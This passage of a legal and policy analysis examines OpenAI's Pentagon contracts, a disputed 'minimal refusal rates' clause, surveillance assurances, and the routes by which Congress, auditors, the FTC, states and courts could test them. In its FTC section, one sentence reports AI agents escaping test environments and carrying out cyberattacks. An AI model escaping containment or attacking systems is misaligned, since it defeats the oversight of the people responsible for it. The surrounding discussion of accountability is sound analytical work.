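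The most disputed document is an amendment labeled "P00003", which expanded OpenAI's 2025 agreement. It lists the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI had to deliver. It defines Mission Models as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003 that day.

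When The Intercept asked the Justice Department lawyer defending the Pentagon whether the document with the refusal clause was final, the lawyer said it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested that the document might be a draft and attributed the confusion to "stray voltage". He promised a full account of how the document had passed through the Pentagon's review, but then stopped replying.

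Days later, the government's lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, with no definite timeline. The Pentagon had not supplied the correct version when The Intercept published its story in September, and it still does not appear to be public.

OpenAI's denial is broader than the Pentagon's. OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said the company had "never agreed" to language requiring minimal refusal rates. He said the Pentagon had proposed the language, OpenAI had rejected it, and the signed contract does not contain it. Pentagon spokesman Jacob Bliss said only that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". His statement would still be true if OpenAI had signed the clause on 6 February and a later amendment had replaced it. Neither man addressed whether the contract requires the same thing in other words.

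Evans can be right only if there were two texts of P00003 and OpenAI accepted the one without the phrase. That is quite possible, since negotiators often exchange several drafts under one number. It would also be reckless for OpenAI to issue such a flat denial if the government was about to release a document that disproved it. But the lawyer's first answer, the signed paper of 6 February, and the absence of a draft marking on anything The Intercept received all count against his account. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to read its interpretation with some care, but the documents came from the government. The Pentagon should be able to resolve the dispute easily by producing the version of P00003 that it says is correct.

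For the Model claim, these papers show that the Pentagon wanted a model that would refuse as little as possible, but not whether OpenAI supplied one. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant "little or no safeguards". The text doesn't say that, so even a signed clause would not disprove the literal claim, though it would be strong evidence against the implied one.

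The contract of 27 February, which covers classified networks, has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted all of it. This section is the most valuable passage in the release for testing the Model claim, because it belongs to the deal that OpenAI was describing when it made the claim on 28 February. The Pentagon has released the equivalent section of P00003, so it will have trouble arguing that the subject is too secret to disclose, though it can answer that it released that section by mistake. A judge could compare the two passages privately. The heading also suggests that the Pentagon was due to receive test results, which would be better evidence of how the model behaves than any definition.

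The release helps less with the Surveillance claim. Its only contract for OpenAI's classified work dates from 27 February, so it can't show whether the parties signed the surveillance language announced on 2 March. The redacted "System Oversight" section gives OpenAI's account some support, since the parties evidently agreed on some form of oversight, but the heading doesn't reveal who oversees whom. The Intercept found no such section in the documents for Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for their classified-network agreements, so it is too early to conclude that those companies agreed to less oversight.

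### What a member of Congress can demand

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, has asked for the contracts twice. In March she wrote to Hegseth and Altman and gave them until 6 April to reply, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Warren Opens Investigation into Pentagon’s Designation of Anthropic As National Security Risk* (2026). On 6 July she wrote to Hegseth again, and to the heads of the seven other companies in the May announcement, asking for replies by 20 July. Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth that, despite earlier requests, the Pentagon had disclosed only that the contracts allow "lawful operational use" on classified systems. No answer to any of these letters appears to be public.

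Her questions are still useful because the companies and the Pentagon could answer them without revealing an operation. She asked Hegseth whether OpenAI's terms on 1 May were the same as on 28 February. The answer would show whether the March amendment took effect. She also asked whether the contracts allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance", and whether the Pentagon uses AI to analyze bulk data about Americans. A truthful yes to the last question would test the Surveillance claim better than more contract language would.

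In her letter to the companies, Warren (2026) asked how much of the queries, data and outputs on a classified network their cleared staff can see. She also asked whether safety researchers must be "in the loop" before a use begins or may learn of it only afterwards. The phrase "in the loop" comes from OpenAI's post, but OpenAI was not among the seven recipients. The March letter went to Altman before anyone had asked the question this precisely.

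Recipients can ignore these letters because a single senator has no power to compel an answer. FOIA doesn't help much either. Its exemptions don't justify withholding information from Congress, but the Justice Department has long read "Congress" to mean the chambers and their committees, so an individual member gets only what any other requester would. A letter can still matter later, because a company that repeats a claim after receiving detailed questions about it will find it harder to say that it never noticed the problem.

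A subpoena is a legal order, and in practice a committee needs the support of its chair or majority to issue one. Warren's party was in the minority in 2026. Someone who defies a congressional subpoena risks prosecution for contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it is unlikely to charge a defense secretary who withheld documents on the president's behalf.

A Senate committee that wanted the OpenAI contract would do better to subpoena OpenAI than the executive branch. A federal statute allows the Senate to ask a court to enforce its subpoenas, but it excludes most cases in which an executive branch official refuses on the government's behalf. A confidentiality clause in the contract would not excuse OpenAI from complying, although the committee would have to handle any classified pages under its own security rules, and the government might intervene to object.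 The FTC could also get OpenAI's copy through a civil investigative demand.

Congress can also require reports by law. In February, Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) listed a proposal before Congress to make the Pentagon report regularly on its use of AI in classified systems. But legal duties to inform Congress have not always worked. According to Raw Story's *Dem blasts Pentagon during Hegseth hearing* (2026), Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, accused the Pentagon in May of refusing to follow the law on briefing members of either party. Congress could enforce a reporting requirement by making some of the Pentagon's funding depend on it, but that again takes a majority.

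### Auditors who can read classified records

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has staff with security clearances and has a legal right to most agency records. Under GAO's protocols, a request from a committee's senior minority member has the same priority as one from its chair. Reed could therefore ask GAO to compare the eight companies' public statements with their signed contracts, even if the committee's majority was not interested.

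The company's records are harder to reach, and GAO's access to them depends on the type of agreement. For prototype deals made as "other transactions" with payments above $5 million, 10 U.S.C. 4022 generally requires a clause that lets GAO examine the records of the companies involved. OpenAI's 2025 agreement had a ceiling of $200 million. If OpenAI's classified work falls under the same statute, GAO may be able to inspect the company's training and testing records as well as the Pentagon's files.

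The statute has several exceptions, though. It doesn't require the clause for a company that, in the previous year, had no other agreement giving the government audit rights. This could exempt an AI developer new to defense work. If the company's only earlier government deals were of the same flexible kind, GAO may examine only the types of records the government could audit under those deals. A senior contracting official can also waive the clause in the public interest, but must notify Congress and GAO before signing. OpenAI's published excerpts don't mention audit rights. A committee could quickly find out whether the Pentagon sent a waiver notice.

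GAO also has trouble forcing an unwilling administration to cooperate. It can sue for agency records, but not for records of activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. When it sued Vice President Dick Cheney in 2002 for records of his energy task force, a district court dismissed the case because the head of GAO lacked standing, and GAO did not appeal. GAO can make recommendations, but it can't fine a company for misleading the public.

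So far GAO has examined how agencies buy and manage AI. In April, its *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) advised them to collect and apply the lessons of earlier purchases. In October, GAO reported on the Pentagon office charged with overseeing the military's responsible use of AI. The office had filled only three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). OpenAI signed its classified deal that month, when the office had very few people to do whatever monitoring the contract promises.

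The Pentagon also has its own inspector general, an internal watchdog who audits the department and investigates complaints. *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026), a June memo announcing a review of earlier AI recommendations, cites the office's legal right of access to "personnel and materials as we determine necessary". The office can also subpoena documents from contractors. It is better placed than any outsider to check the Surveillance claim because it can compare the contract with records of what analysts asked the system to do.

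The June review doesn't do that. It follows up on five earlier reports, all written before OpenAI's classified deal. One is a 2024 evaluation of how the Pentagon's chief AI office governs and acquires AI. Two others are classified, including a February report on how the agency that analyzes satellite imagery uses Maven, a military AI program. The public may never read what the inspector general finds about a classified system, but members of Congress with the right clearances could, and they could press for an unclassified summary.

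The inspector general's independence is also limited. By law, the defense secretary can stop an audit that requires access to operational plans, intelligence or certain other sensitive matters, but must tell Congress. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) describes a September letter in which Reed and two other senior Democrats asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate reported AI failures. These included an airstrike in Iran for which an AI targeting platform reportedly used outdated map data. The request suggests that inspectors general do not get such access automatically.

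Trump fired the previous Pentagon inspector general in January 2025, along with many others across the government. The office still later published a finding that Hegseth had violated policy in his use of the messaging app Signal, which led Democrats to call for his resignation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats call for Hegseth to resign*. The office has been less accommodating to Congress. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley had spent years asking about a canceled Pentagon cloud-computing contract. In a June letter, Grassley (2026) said the office had in effect told him and his Judiciary Committee colleagues that they had no business overseeing the department. The office would find it harder to refuse a request from the committees that directly oversee the Pentagon.

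The Pentagon's office for operational testing is unlikely to provide public evidence about the Model claim. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over weapons that failed in combat or in trials, to judge independently whether new systems work. But it mainly tests major weapons programs, which are much larger than a $200 million prototype, and it lost about 74 percent of its staff under Hegseth. In August 2026, Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that the office had put its annual reports behind a login that requires a military identity card. A Pentagon official said that adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from the reports. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) objected that all of them were unclassified. If the Pentagon now withholds test results that it used to publish for aircraft and missiles,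 it is unlikely to publish them for a language model.

### Employees, and what a company may publish

An OpenAI engineer with a clearance may know whether the Pentagon's model refuses fewer requests than ChatGPT and what analysts ask it to do. Under 10 U.S.C. 4701, a defense contractor may not punish an employee for reporting a violation of law related to a defense contract, gross mismanagement of the contract, or a substantial danger to public safety. This protection covers reports to a member of Congress, an inspector general, GAO, the officials who manage the contract, or managers at the company who handle misconduct, but not reports to journalists.

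That protection covers some disclosures more clearly than others. An engineer who saw the Pentagon illegally track Americans would be reporting a violation of law. One who saw a lawful use that contradicted OpenAI's blog post would have a weaker case under this statute, since exaggerating to the public is not obviously mismanagement of a defense contract. The FTC or the SEC would be a better place for that complaint. The statute is also written for contracts and grants, so someone working under an "other transaction" agreement should ask a lawyer whether it applies. The statute excludes the intelligence agencies, for which Congress has set up separate channels through inspectors general and the intelligence committees.

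People with security clearances sign a nondisclosure agreement with the government, and giving classified information to someone who isn't authorized to receive it, even a senator's aide, can be a crime. Under the agreement, they keep the right to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general through approved channels. The law forbids agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation for such a report, but courts rarely question clearance decisions, and an engineer who loses a clearance can no longer do the job.

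The internal channels are also less inviting than they once were. In September 2025, Hegseth announced an overhaul of the military's watchdogs and told generals and admirals that there would be no more anonymous complaints. In a letter to him about whistleblowers, House Oversight Democrats cited the speech and the alarm it caused. Even with an anonymous complaint, an engineer on a small team might reasonably expect to be identified.

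A company's confidentiality agreement restricts an employee less than a security clearance does. It can't lawfully stop an employee from reporting fraud or abuse in a defense contract to the proper investigators, but an employee who talks to a reporter or a researcher could still face penalties. An employee who wants to help the public without disclosing secrets could give an investigator the title of a test report, for example, or the number of an amendment, so that an auditor could request that specific document.

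Many defense contracts contain a standard clause, DFARS 252.204-7000, that forbids the contractor to release even unclassified information about the contract without written approval from the contracting officer. The contractor has to request approval at least ten business days before the release. There are exceptions for information that is already public and for some basic research. If OpenAI's agreement includes this clause, the company would need approval to publish the full text.

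The clause doesn't apply automatically to an other transaction agreement, because the ordinary procurement rules don't govern those agreements. The parties would have had to include it or something similar, and the published excerpts don't show whether they did. OpenAI's conduct suggests that any restriction was flexible. It published contract language one day after reaching the deal, far less than ten business days, so it either needed no approval or got it very quickly. Mulligan said that she was not obligated to share more, which doesn't mean that the contract forbade it.

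A company that cites such a restriction should be able to say whether it has asked the Pentagon for permission to disclose. If the Pentagon has refused, the Pentagon is responsible for the secrecy, but if the company has never asked, it is at least partly responsible. Securities rules also let companies leave some confidential terms out of their public filings.

### When secrecy ends a lawsuit

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents and force its executives to testify under oath. But the plaintiff needs a legal claim and usually has to survive a motion to dismiss before seeing any documents. Even then, a judge may order both sides to keep the contract confidential. The public still tends to learn something from the rulings. For example, it learned from Anthropic's suit how little control the company had over Claude Gov.

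The government can stop this process early by invoking the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The modern rule comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A B-29 bomber had crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued for negligence. When they asked for the accident report, the Air Force refused, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The widows settled for less than the trial court had awarded them.

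*Reynolds* requires the head of the department to consider the matter personally and then claim the privilege formally. A judge must then decide, sometimes without looking at the documents, whether there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. The accident report became public decades later. It described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment. The families asked the courts to reopen the case, but a federal appeals court refused in 2005, partly because details of how the bomber worked might have been sensitive in the 1950s. The case is a good reason for judges to read a document before accepting that it is secret.

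In 1991, the Navy canceled a contract with General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to build a stealth aircraft, the A-12, because the companies had fallen behind. It demanded $1.35 billion back. The companies replied that the government had caused the delay by withholding what it already knew about stealth technology. A court could not test that defense without exposing military secrets. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously held that neither side could recover anything from the other and left them where they had stood when the suit began.

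OpenAI could run into the same problem if it tried to enforce its red lines. Suppose it learned that the Pentagon had used its models to monitor Americans, and sued for breach of contract. The Pentagon might defend the use as lawful foreign intelligence work and claim that the proof was secret. A court following *General Dynamics* could leave the parties where they were, and any OpenAI models still running on the Pentagon's network could keep running. A right to terminate is therefore much more useful if OpenAI can exercise it by switching off its own cloud service than if it first has to win in court.

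The government can also intervene in a case between private parties. In *Restis v. American Coalition Against Nuclear Iran*, a Greek shipping magnate sued an advocacy group for defamation after it accused him of doing business with Iran. The government intervened and claimed the privilege, and in 2015 a federal judge in New York dismissed the case. The public never learned what the secret was or which agency it belonged to. A consumer or shareholder who sued OpenAI over the Surveillance claim could lose in the same way if the case depended on what the Pentagon had done with the system.

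A narrower case would be safer. Only the government can claim the state secrets privilege, and it covers particular secrets, not everything a company has said about a military contract. To argue that the February contract did not contain the explicit exclusion OpenAI described, a plaintiff needs the wording of a few clauses and the emails of the people who wrote the blog post, but no evidence of any surveillance operation. The Model claim is harder to separate from military secrets if the proof consists of tests on a classified network. It is easier if OpenAI trained and tested the same model on its own unclassified systems before delivering it, because the company would then have its own record of how often the model refused. If the only tests are classified, someone with a clearance would have to read the results and report a conclusion that the public can use.

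## Bringing a deception case under consumer protection law

A company can violate Section 5 of the FTC Act by making a misleading statement it sincerely believes, so the FTC does not have to prove that anyone lied. A case about OpenAI's Pentagon post could therefore rest mostly on the contract and the company's test records.

### The three elements of deception

The FTC (1983) explained its test for deception in a letter to Congress, the *Policy Statement on Deception*, which the agency still applies. The FTC has to find a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The statement, omission or practice also has to be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

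Because a statement only has to be likely to mislead, the FTC doesn't need to find a customer who was misled. The words of an express claim establish its meaning. For an implied claim, the FTC reads the whole document, and if the meaning still isn't clear, it needs outside evidence such as a consumer survey. Kraft, for example, ran ads about calcium for children that said it used five ounces of milk in each of its cheese slices. That was true, but processing removed about 30 percent of the calcium. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's order against Kraft in 1992.

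A company isn't responsible for every misunderstanding, such as the FTC's example of a buyer who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if reasonable people could read a sentence in two ways and one is false, the company is liable for the false reading. Accurate details further down the page may not correct a false headline, because many people read only the headline.

The FTC presumes that express claims are material, because a business is unlikely to promote something its customers don't care about. It presumes the same of implied claims the company intended to make, and it treats claims that significantly involve safety as material. For other claims, it may need evidence of materiality, such as a survey or proof that products with the advertised feature sell for more. It generally does not pursue puffery or honest opinions whose limits consumers understand.

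### Evidence the company must already have

Under the substantiation rule, a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The rule comes from a 1972 case about Un-Burn, a sunburn product that Pfizer advertised as numbing the nerves in the skin. The FTC dismissed the complaint against Pfizer but kept the rule and restated it in a 1984 policy statement.

A company that advertises a particular level of proof, for example with the words "tests prove", must have that proof. If the company doesn't advertise a particular level, the FTC decides how much evidence it needs by weighing six factors: the type of claim, the type of product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would consider reasonable.

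Under this rule, the FTC could test the Surveillance claim without proving what Pentagon analysts have done with the models, which is the hardest part. It could instead ask what evidence OpenAI had on 28 February, when it told the public it was "confident that this cannot happen".

The factors suggest a demanding standard. If the reassurance was false, people could be put under surveillance they cannot detect. OpenAI could test the classifiers by having its own staff attempt forbidden searches, which would cost little compared with building the system. Experts would probably expect such tests, because researchers often find ways around refusals. OpenAI had been negotiating for only two days, so it may have had little evidence specific to this deal, but it could also rely on tests from earlier deployments if the controls were similar.

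### From a demand for documents to an order

The FTC usually begins with a civil investigative demand, which can require documents, written answers and testimony. The company can ask the agency to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it, and courts usually do so when the demand is reasonably specific and relevant to a lawful investigation. The FTC keeps what it receives confidential, and the material is exempt from disclosure under FOIA, so the agency could obtain OpenAI's contract without the public seeing it. OpenAI also couldn't give classified pages to FTC staff who lack the right clearances.

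The commissioners then vote on whether they have "reason to believe" that the company broke the law. If they do, they can bring the case before the agency's own administrative judge, with an appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal appeals court. They can also sue in a federal trial court for an injunction. Many companies settle instead, and the FTC publishes a complaint along with the order. The public could learn more about a secret contract from even a short complaint than from a long investigation that ends without a public statement.

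Most first violations of Section 5 carry no civil penalty. The FTC can seek penalties when a company violates an existing order or a specific FTC rule, or when it knowingly does something the agency has already found deceptive in a litigated case. OpenAI's statements about the Pentagon don't obviously fit any of these categories. If the FTC obtained an order against OpenAI, each later violation of that order could carry a penalty of more than $50,000.

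The FTC used to recover money for consumers by going straight to court, but the Supreme Court ended this in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). A trial court had ordered Scott Tucker, a payday lender who misled borrowers about what they would owe, to pay about $1.27 billion. The justices unanimously held that the section of the law the FTC had used allows injunctions but not repayment. The FTC can still obtain refunds, but more slowly, by first winning an administrative order and then persuading a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It generally has three years to start this process, so the deadline for OpenAI's original post is the end of February 2029.

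Refunds would be hard to calculate. Most people use ChatGPT for free, so they have no payment to refund. A subscriber who stayed because of the post still received the service they paid for, so the FTC would have to estimate what the post's reassurance was worth.

### What the FTC has done about AI claims

*Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) lists several recent AI cases as ordinary uses of deception law. Sayyed, who used to run the FTC's policy planning office, argues that the traditional test works unchanged when a company makes a specific claim that evidence could disprove.

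Evolv Technologies sells walk-through security scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. It said its AI could detect weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. The FTC sued in November 2024, alleging that the scanners missed weapons in schools and raised alarms over laptops and binders. In October 2022, a student got a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed another student. Under the settlement, Evolv may not make unsupported claims about what its scanners detect, and it had to let certain schools cancel their contracts.

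IntelliVision sold facial recognition software that it described as free of gender and racial bias and trained on millions of faces. According to the FTC, the training images came from only about 100,000 people, and the company had created variants of those images. Government tests had found that the software's error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The FTC's January 2025 order prohibits the company from misrepresenting accuracy and bias, and requires it to support such claims with competent testing.

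Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that independent tests had found it only 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text, barely better than guessing. The underlying model was trained to classify academic writing, but Workado marketed the tool for blog posts and many other kinds of text. In August 2025 the FTC finalized an order requiring Workado to keep evidence for its accuracy claims, notify customers and file compliance reports.

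None of the three paid a fine or refunds under these orders, but a fourth company, DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", paid $193,000. All four companies settled, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC's theory was right.

The IntelliVision case is the most useful for the Model claim, because it concerned how a company had trained a model, which customers couldn't check. OpenAI could also have a problem like Workado's, because a control that works well in one setting may work badly in another. Good test results on ordinary ChatGPT conversations might be weak evidence of how a control handles requests from a military analyst. But all these companies were describing products to potential buyers, while OpenAI was describing one customer's product to everyone else.

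### Whether a Pentagon contract concerns consumers

The Pentagon can read its own contract, so OpenAI's post is unlikely to have deceived it about the terms. The FTC would instead have to argue that the post misled people who use or pay for ChatGPT. These people are consumers, but they can't buy the version that OpenAI described.

The FTC's definition of materiality could support this argument, because a claim only has to be likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct "regarding a product". People often care about facts that don't change how a product works. For example, the FTC polices "Made in USA" labels, and its Green Guides cover environmental marketing. OpenAI could reply that those claims still describe the product being sold, while its post described a separate deal by the same seller. This objection is serious, and the earlier AI cases don't resolve it.

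The Surveillance claim concerns consumers more directly than the Model claim does. An American who reads it may be deciding whether to pay a company whose technology could help the government watch them. The Model claim matters to most ChatGPT users only indirectly, as a reason to believe OpenAI can enforce its red lines.

Some evidence suggests that consumers cared. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) reports that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300 percent in the days after the announcement. Claude temporarily replaced ChatGPT as the top app in the United States. This helps the FTC answer the argument that nobody chooses a chatbot because of a military contract.

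The rise in app deletions doesn't prove that OpenAI's assurances were material. The people who deleted the app evidently didn't find them reassuring enough. The FTC would need to show that other people stayed, or came back, because of what OpenAI told them. Some of those who left may have objected to any military work, or wanted to support Anthropic, and no contract wording would have kept them. Glover also doesn't give a baseline for the percentage. If one user in a thousand normally deletes the app on a given day, a 300 percent increase means four in a thousand.

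OpenAI probably has better evidence than the download charts. It may have asked departing subscribers why they were canceling, and it can see whether cancellations slowed after the post of 28 February or the amendment of 2 March. Internal messages might show that it published the post to stop people from leaving, which would be strong evidence of materiality. The FTC could also run an experiment in which some ChatGPT users read the post with the two test claims and others read it without them. If both groups were equally willing to keep paying, that would seriously weaken the case.

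Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and consumer hardware work, resigned on 7 March over the deal. Her resignation suggests the terms mattered to some employees, but Section 5 protects consumers, not employees.

### The two test claims under Section 5

The FTC's best case on surveillance would be the narrow one about OpenAI's 28 February statement that the exclusion "was made explicit in our contract". The clauses published that day don't support this statement, and the FTC would presume that it was material because it was an express claim.

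OpenAI would point out that it printed the relevant clauses on the same page, so readers could judge for themselves. But an ordinary reader could not have understood the clauses, because their effect depended on surveillance statutes, an executive order and Pentagon directives. Even OpenAI's head of national security was wrong about whether the Pentagon could analyze purchased data. The FTC's guidance that accurate text may not correct a misleading headline would apply.

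The March amendment weakens the case for an injunction, because the contract now appears to contain an explicit limit, but it doesn't change what OpenAI claimed in February. OpenAI placed the update at the top of the post and left the February text underneath. If the parties never signed the March language, or if a definition elsewhere makes it meaningless, the FTC would have a current misstatement to pursue as well as the old one.

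The broader promise that nobody will use the technology for mass surveillance is a poor basis for a case unless a misuse becomes public. The FTC could still challenge OpenAI's confidence in that promise, because the FTC's rule on opinions is close to the one in *Omnicare*. A warning from OpenAI's lawyers or safety staff before the company published the promise would be important evidence.

The Model claim is probably true if read literally, since OpenAI would hardly need to remove every guardrail to satisfy the Pentagon. The FTC would have a more promising case against the implied claim that the protections are much like ChatGPT's, but it would probably need a survey showing that readers inferred this, as well as tests of whether the model refuses requests that cross a red line.

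Glover quotes a later LinkedIn post by OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan that would also interest an investigator. Mulligan wrote that the Pentagon "was not asking us to modify how our models behave". Her statement is consistent with the Pentagon's proposal of "minimal refusal rates" only if that proposal belonged to the separate 2025 agreement, as the released amendment suggests. If the redacted section of the classified contract contains similar language, her statement will be hard to defend.

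The same test would give different results for the other companies. Anthropic's claim that it insisted on two bans would pass, because the government didn't dispute it in court. Google's support for a "consensus" would be deceptive only if the FTC could show that readers understood it as a claim about the contract. xAI's silence would be harder to challenge. Section 5 covers omissions, but the FTC noted in 1983 that an omission isn't necessarily deceptive just because consumers would benefit from the information. The agency would have to identify something xAI did, or an expectation its customers reasonably had, that made the silence misleading.

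### The 2026 investigation and the proposed policy

The FTC is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. It opened the probe in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Both companies had reported incidents in which their AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

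On 14 October the agency sent each company a civil investigative demand of more than 50 pages, seeking documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name the companies. No complaint against either company appears to be public.

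Nothing reported so far suggests that the FTC is interested in the Pentagon agreements. Still, a demand for marketing materials and documents about safeguards could cover OpenAI's post and the evidence behind it, depending on the wording. If the demand covers only consumer products, the FTC can send another.

On 1 July the FTC also proposed a policy statement on what it calls the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. It argues that AI companies have led consumers to expect the best answer the technology can give, so a company would deceive them if it secretly designed a model to pursue some other goal. The proposal followed an executive order, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

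In his comment, Sayyed agrees that companies should disclose objectives that consumers wouldn't expect, but he argues that the FTC has skipped several steps. It draws one implied promise from different companies' slogans, such as "Like an expert in your pocket", although much of this language is puffery. It also presumes that the promise is material, although it said in 1983 that it would take special care over materiality for some implied claims. He also objects that the examples of hidden goals concern "equity" and "left-wing ideology", while the proposal exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity. A user who meets an undisclosed safety refusal also gets something other than the answer they asked for.

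Sayyed's criticism is convincing. He suggests a neutral rule, under which an undisclosed design goal is deceptive if consumers demonstrably expected something else and the difference matters to them. That rule would suit the Model claim, because it would cover companies that secretly reduce a model's refusals as well as those that secretly add them. But the FTC doesn't need the rule for such a case, because the 1983 test already covers OpenAI's express claims about the Pentagon's model.

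### State attorneys general

Every state has a consumer protection law, and many resemble Section 5. These state laws often allow civil penalties for a first violation, so a state case could cost a company more than an FTC case. State officials don't need the FTC's permission to sue.

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing of its dangers, and names Altman personally as a defendant. The marketing it cites ranges from specific assurances to parents that the product is safe for teenagers to statements closer to puffery, such as Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Under Florida law, judges must give great weight to the FTC's interpretations of Section 5, so a ruling on these statements could be useful elsewhere.

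The parties spent the first months of the case disputing which court should hear it. Florida had written in its complaint that it was making no federal claims. By July, the case was before a federal judge, Aileen Cannon, and Florida was trying to return it to state court, according to Breckenridge (2026), *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*. A federal judge sent it back in September, according to Dickerson (2026), *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

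On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction. It would stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of government actions on technology, lists that motion as the latest event and the case as still under deliberation.

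Eight more states sued on 14 October, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous advice. They also allege that OpenAI misleads people into thinking ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The testing allegation is close to the Model claim, since in both cases OpenAI vouches for safety work that outsiders can't inspect. If a state obtains OpenAI's testing records, those records may also show what the company normally does before it calls a model safety-trained.

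States have forced very large settlements by working together. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by nearly every state, Fortune reported. But in those cases, injured children and their parents could testify. A state that sued over the Pentagon post would have to explain what its residents lost, and it generally couldn't compel the Pentagon to produce records for a state court. Its strongest case would be about what OpenAI knew and what it told the public.

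### Private plaintiffs and rival companies

Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, so they have to use state law, and many state laws require them to show that the deception cost them money. A paying subscriber could say they would have canceled if they had known the truth, but a free user would struggle to show a loss. OpenAI's consumer terms have required most US users to take disputes to individual arbitration, which makes a class action difficult. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports dozens of private suits against the company. The District of Columbia is a more promising place for a case about the Pentagon post, because its law lets public interest groups sue on behalf of consumers, as Earth Island did against Coca-Cola.

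A rival AI company could sue under the Lanham Act, a federal trademark law that also covers false advertising. It applies when a company misrepresents its own or someone else's products or commercial activities in advertising or promotion. The plaintiff must show that the misrepresentation was material and harmed its sales or reputation. If the statement is literally false, courts generally presume that it deceived people, but if it is only misleading, the plaintiff needs evidence of how customers understood it. A plaintiff that wins can get an injunction and sometimes damages or the defendant's profits.

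OpenAI's comparisons with other labs are the natural target for a deception case. It claimed "more guardrails" than Anthropic, and wrote that other labs "have reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and that they relied mainly on usage policies. In the FAQ it introduced a similar claim with "We know", which is much harder to defend as an opinion than "We think".

Anthropic would nevertheless have a weak case. Its statements to the California court about Claude Gov support OpenAI's claim that other labs relied primarily on usage policies. Anthropic could still dispute the claim that it had reduced its guardrails, but it would have to explain how Claude Gov differs from the commercial version. Proving harm would be even harder, because Claude gained users after OpenAI's announcement, and the president and the Pentagon, not OpenAI's blog post, caused Anthropic to lose its government work.

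Google or xAI could argue that OpenAI's remark about "other AI labs" referred to them too, but they would have the same difficulty proving that they lost business because of it. All three companies might also hesitate to sue, because OpenAI could then demand to see their own Pentagon contracts. A judge could restrict the most sensitive documents to outside lawyers, so even a successful case might not make any contract public.

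### The free speech defense

OpenAI could argue that the post was part of a political debate about AI and the military. This matters because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech but strongly protects speech on public issues, even when some of it is wrong. The FTC (2016) says it decides whether speech is commercial using factors from a case against R.J. Reynolds, a tobacco company that published an essay-style advertisement in the 1980s disputing the evidence linking smoking to heart disease. The factors include whether a company paid to publish the message, whether the message describes a product, and whether the speaker had an economic motive.

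The closest case is *Kasky v. Nike*. Critics had accused Nike of mistreating workers in its suppliers' Asian factories, and the company defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities. Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued in 1998, claiming that these statements were false. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled four to three that the statements were commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers, even though it was also taking part in a public controversy.

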